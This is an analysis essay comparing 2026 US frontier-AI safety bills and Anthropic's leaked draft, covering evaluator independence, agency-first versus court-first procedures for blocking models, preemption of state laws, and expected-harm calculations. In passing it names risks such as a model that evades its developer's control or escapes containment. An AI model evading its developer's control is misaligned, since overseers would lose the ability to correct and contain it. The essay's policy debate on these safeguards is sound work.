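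The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different proposal, points out that there are only about five frontier labs. It suggests that government testing at that scale could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. The point about speed seems right, and five customers also seem unlikely to support a competitive market. But White House officials have told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so Congress would need to require publication if it chose SAFE's approach.

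The Senate negotiators were arguing about the same thing in September. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

Anthropic's draft has the weakest rules for testers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with Commerce, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". A developer therefore couldn't pay only for a pass, but it could still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and doesn't let Commerce set any. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome"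 audits.

### What happens if nobody decides

Under MONITOR, a developer may not release a model until Commerce approves it, so a staff shortage at the office delays the release. Under the other proposals, a developer may release a model unless somebody intervenes, so the developer can go ahead if the office is slow or reluctant to act.

The Institute for Security and Technology was commenting on a plan with the second kind of default. CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release the model once a deadline passed. The institute warned that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release.

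Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. But under a statute, a developer that Commerce turned down could challenge the decision in court, and officials would have to justify it. Anthropic had neither protection in June. The drawback is that a hostile or disorganized administration could keep a safe model off the market by not answering, though judges can order an agency to decide if it delays unreasonably.

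The July version of FRONTIER assigned most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office would have to be set up before it could test anything. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating this position in a single line among the definitions, even though the under secretary would have to establish all the required regulations and procedures within 180 days. Under secretaries normally need Senate confirmation, which could use up much of that time.

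Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. But the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, and could use it during those 18 months to halt models while few of the act's safety standards were in force. That would resemble Lutnick's position in June, except that the statute would at least define the kind of danger that justifies an order.

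### A speed limit on AI research

SAFE goes further than the other bills because it covers how fast a company's models improve. CAISI could require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop models. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

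How fast AI should advance is mostly a question of values, so Congress would be handing an agency a very large decision. Stating the power so explicitly would help the law survive a court challenge, but Congress would also need to state the limit's purpose.

Enforcement would be difficult. Suppose CAISI told Anthropic not to let its models improve more than twice as fast as they did before October 2025. METR's estimates of that speedup varied widely with the method. CAISI could find a violation and Anthropic could deny it using the same data, and a judge would probably have to accept either conclusion as reasonable. A limit on computation or a rule about human sign-off would be easier to check.

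### One model, two procedures

A commerce secretary who thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal would block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. That includes the earlier model that failed its test, which has a 37% chance.

**The agency acts and the developer sues.** Under a law like SAFE, the secretary issues an order with reasons, and the developer has to hold the model back from that day. The developer argues in court, correctly, that the model is probably safe. But the judge decides only whether a reasonable official could have blocked it on this evidence. The secretary probably wins unless the statute allows such an order only when danger is more likely than not.

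The next secretary might regard the two mistakes as equally bad and let an identical model out, so an agency-first law doesn't guarantee caution.

**The government must persuade a judge.** Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Commerce then asks a federal court for an order and makes its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

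If the judge applies the usual civil standard, the government loses, because a 37% chance that the model is dangerous is less than 50%. Its lawyers could argue, perhaps successfully, that they need to prove only a risk, and that a 37% chance is a risk in the ordinary sense of the word. But they would also have to show that the risk was imminent, and the developer would call experts to explain that nearly two thirds of the models that fail this test are safe.

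The draft also requires the judge to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This omission could decide the case. If wrongly blocking the model does 1 unit of harm and wrongly allowing it does 9, the expected harm is 0.63 × 1 = 0.63 from blocking it and 0.37 × 9 = 3.33 from allowing it, so a judge who compared the two would block it. A sensible judge might well consider both anyway, since the case is about a catastrophe, but the developer's lawyers would argue that the text mentions only the harm from an order.

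### Errors, delay and abuse

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 215 failed the test and 80 of those were dangerous. An agency that blocked all 215 would wrongly block 135 safe models, while a court that refused every order would wrongly allow 80 dangerous ones. If a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the court's mistakes do more than five times as much harm as the agency's (80 × 9 = 720, against 135). The agency does less harm if a wrongful release is more than about 1.7 times as bad, and below that ratio, the court does.

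Much of this gap comes from the standard of proof rather than from who decides. Congress could require the government to go to court first and tell the judge to grant an order whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. The judge would then block the same model the secretary would have blocked. Anthropic's draft is demanding because it combines a judge who decides first, no deference to anyone, and a requirement that the risk be imminent.

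If an agency acts first, delay hurts the developer, who could lose the market for a safe model during a lawsuit as long as Anthropic's against the Pentagon. If the government has to go to court first, delay hurts the public, because a dangerous model may be in use while the lawyers argue. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, normally for up to 14 days, but only if the government requests one in time. The best argument for letting an agency act first is that a developer can still release a model after a delay, but nobody can recall published files.

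The best argument for going to court first is that officials may abuse the power to block models, and judges are the only decision makers in these proposals whom the president can't fire. All three December bills put their new regulator in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order in June came with no explanation, and one of the two courts in the Pentagon dispute found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. If the government has to produce its evidence before it blocks a model, a company with no case against it loses only its legal fees.

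By the figures above, blocking the 37% model does 2.70 units of net good (3.33 − 0.63). Suppose officials also abuse their power by blocking a rival's or a critic's model that had passed its test and has only a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. This does about 0.75 units of net harm (0.975 × 1 − 0.025 × 9). If the stricter, court-first law would stop both orders and an agency-first law would allow both, the agency-first law is better unless abusive orders outnumber honest ones by more than 3.6 to 1.

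That conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of nine. If a wrongful release is only twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, the honest order does 0.11 units of good and the abusive one does 0.925 units of harm. One abusive order for every eight honest ones would then be enough to favor the court-first law. The calculation overstates the harm from agency-first laws because a reviewing judge would overturn some of the abusive orders. But it also understates that harm by leaving out what companies do to avoid an order. A developer that knows the secretary can shut down its best product overnight may stop criticizing the government or make concessions in private.

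### When Commerce doesn't want to act

Both procedures begin with the Commerce Department. If the administration favors a developer, the secretary can decline to issue an order or go to court, and outsiders will rarely be able to sue over that decision. MONITOR requires an approval, but an official friendly to the developer could grant it.

States could fill that gap, which is why so much of the argument concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves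 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the larger June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the harm from its preemption of state laws outweighed the benefits of the rest.

The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI and, as Hashim explains, would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under that rule, a state judge probably couldn't grant the freeze on new models that the nonprofits in San Francisco have requested. If Commerce chose not to go to federal court, nobody else could stop a model before it did harm.

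Lawsuits for damages are another backup, because an injured person can sue without anyone's permission. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which seems to cover the Hugging Face attack. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

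### Anthropic in June and in October

Anthropic said on June 12, the day Lutnick restricted its models, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. When the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in" the company's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June.

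The draft partly fits what the company said in June. It gives the government a statutory route to blocking a model, and a court case is about as transparent as any government process. But the government can only ask a judge to block the model, and the judge gives the opinion of the government's experts no special weight. Someone who read the June statement might reasonably have expected a law under which officials decide and courts review their decisions, as in most regulation of dangerous products.

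Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and may make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, because Lutnick needed only a letter in June, while under the draft, according to Politico, the government could block a model only if it met the draft's test. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by an erratic administration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thinks Anthropic is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

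Those motives don't determine whether the design is good. A company that has just been through an unexplained shutdown has learned from experience what officials may do with a broad power. It would also benefit if officials found it hard to block its models, and both facts are reasons to read the draft closely.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that Anthropic's draft lets technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. The draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* uses them too. But the critics have a point about how the draft uses them. SB 53 uses the figures mainly to determine which risks a developer has to plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene at all, so the government could not act against a model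 that threatened 40 lives.

The draft's most serious fault may be its rigidity. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states would lose much of their power to act, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Congress took years to abandon a measure of computer speed that its own auditors had called invalid. Hashim finds the draft's rigidity indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI systems might be fully improving themselves next year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that a bill overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

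Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security at AI companies, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections. A spokesperson had earlier defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". If Anthropic publishes a revision, whether the government could ever stop the 37% model will depend more on the word "imminent" and the instruction to decide "without deference" than on the preemption clause.
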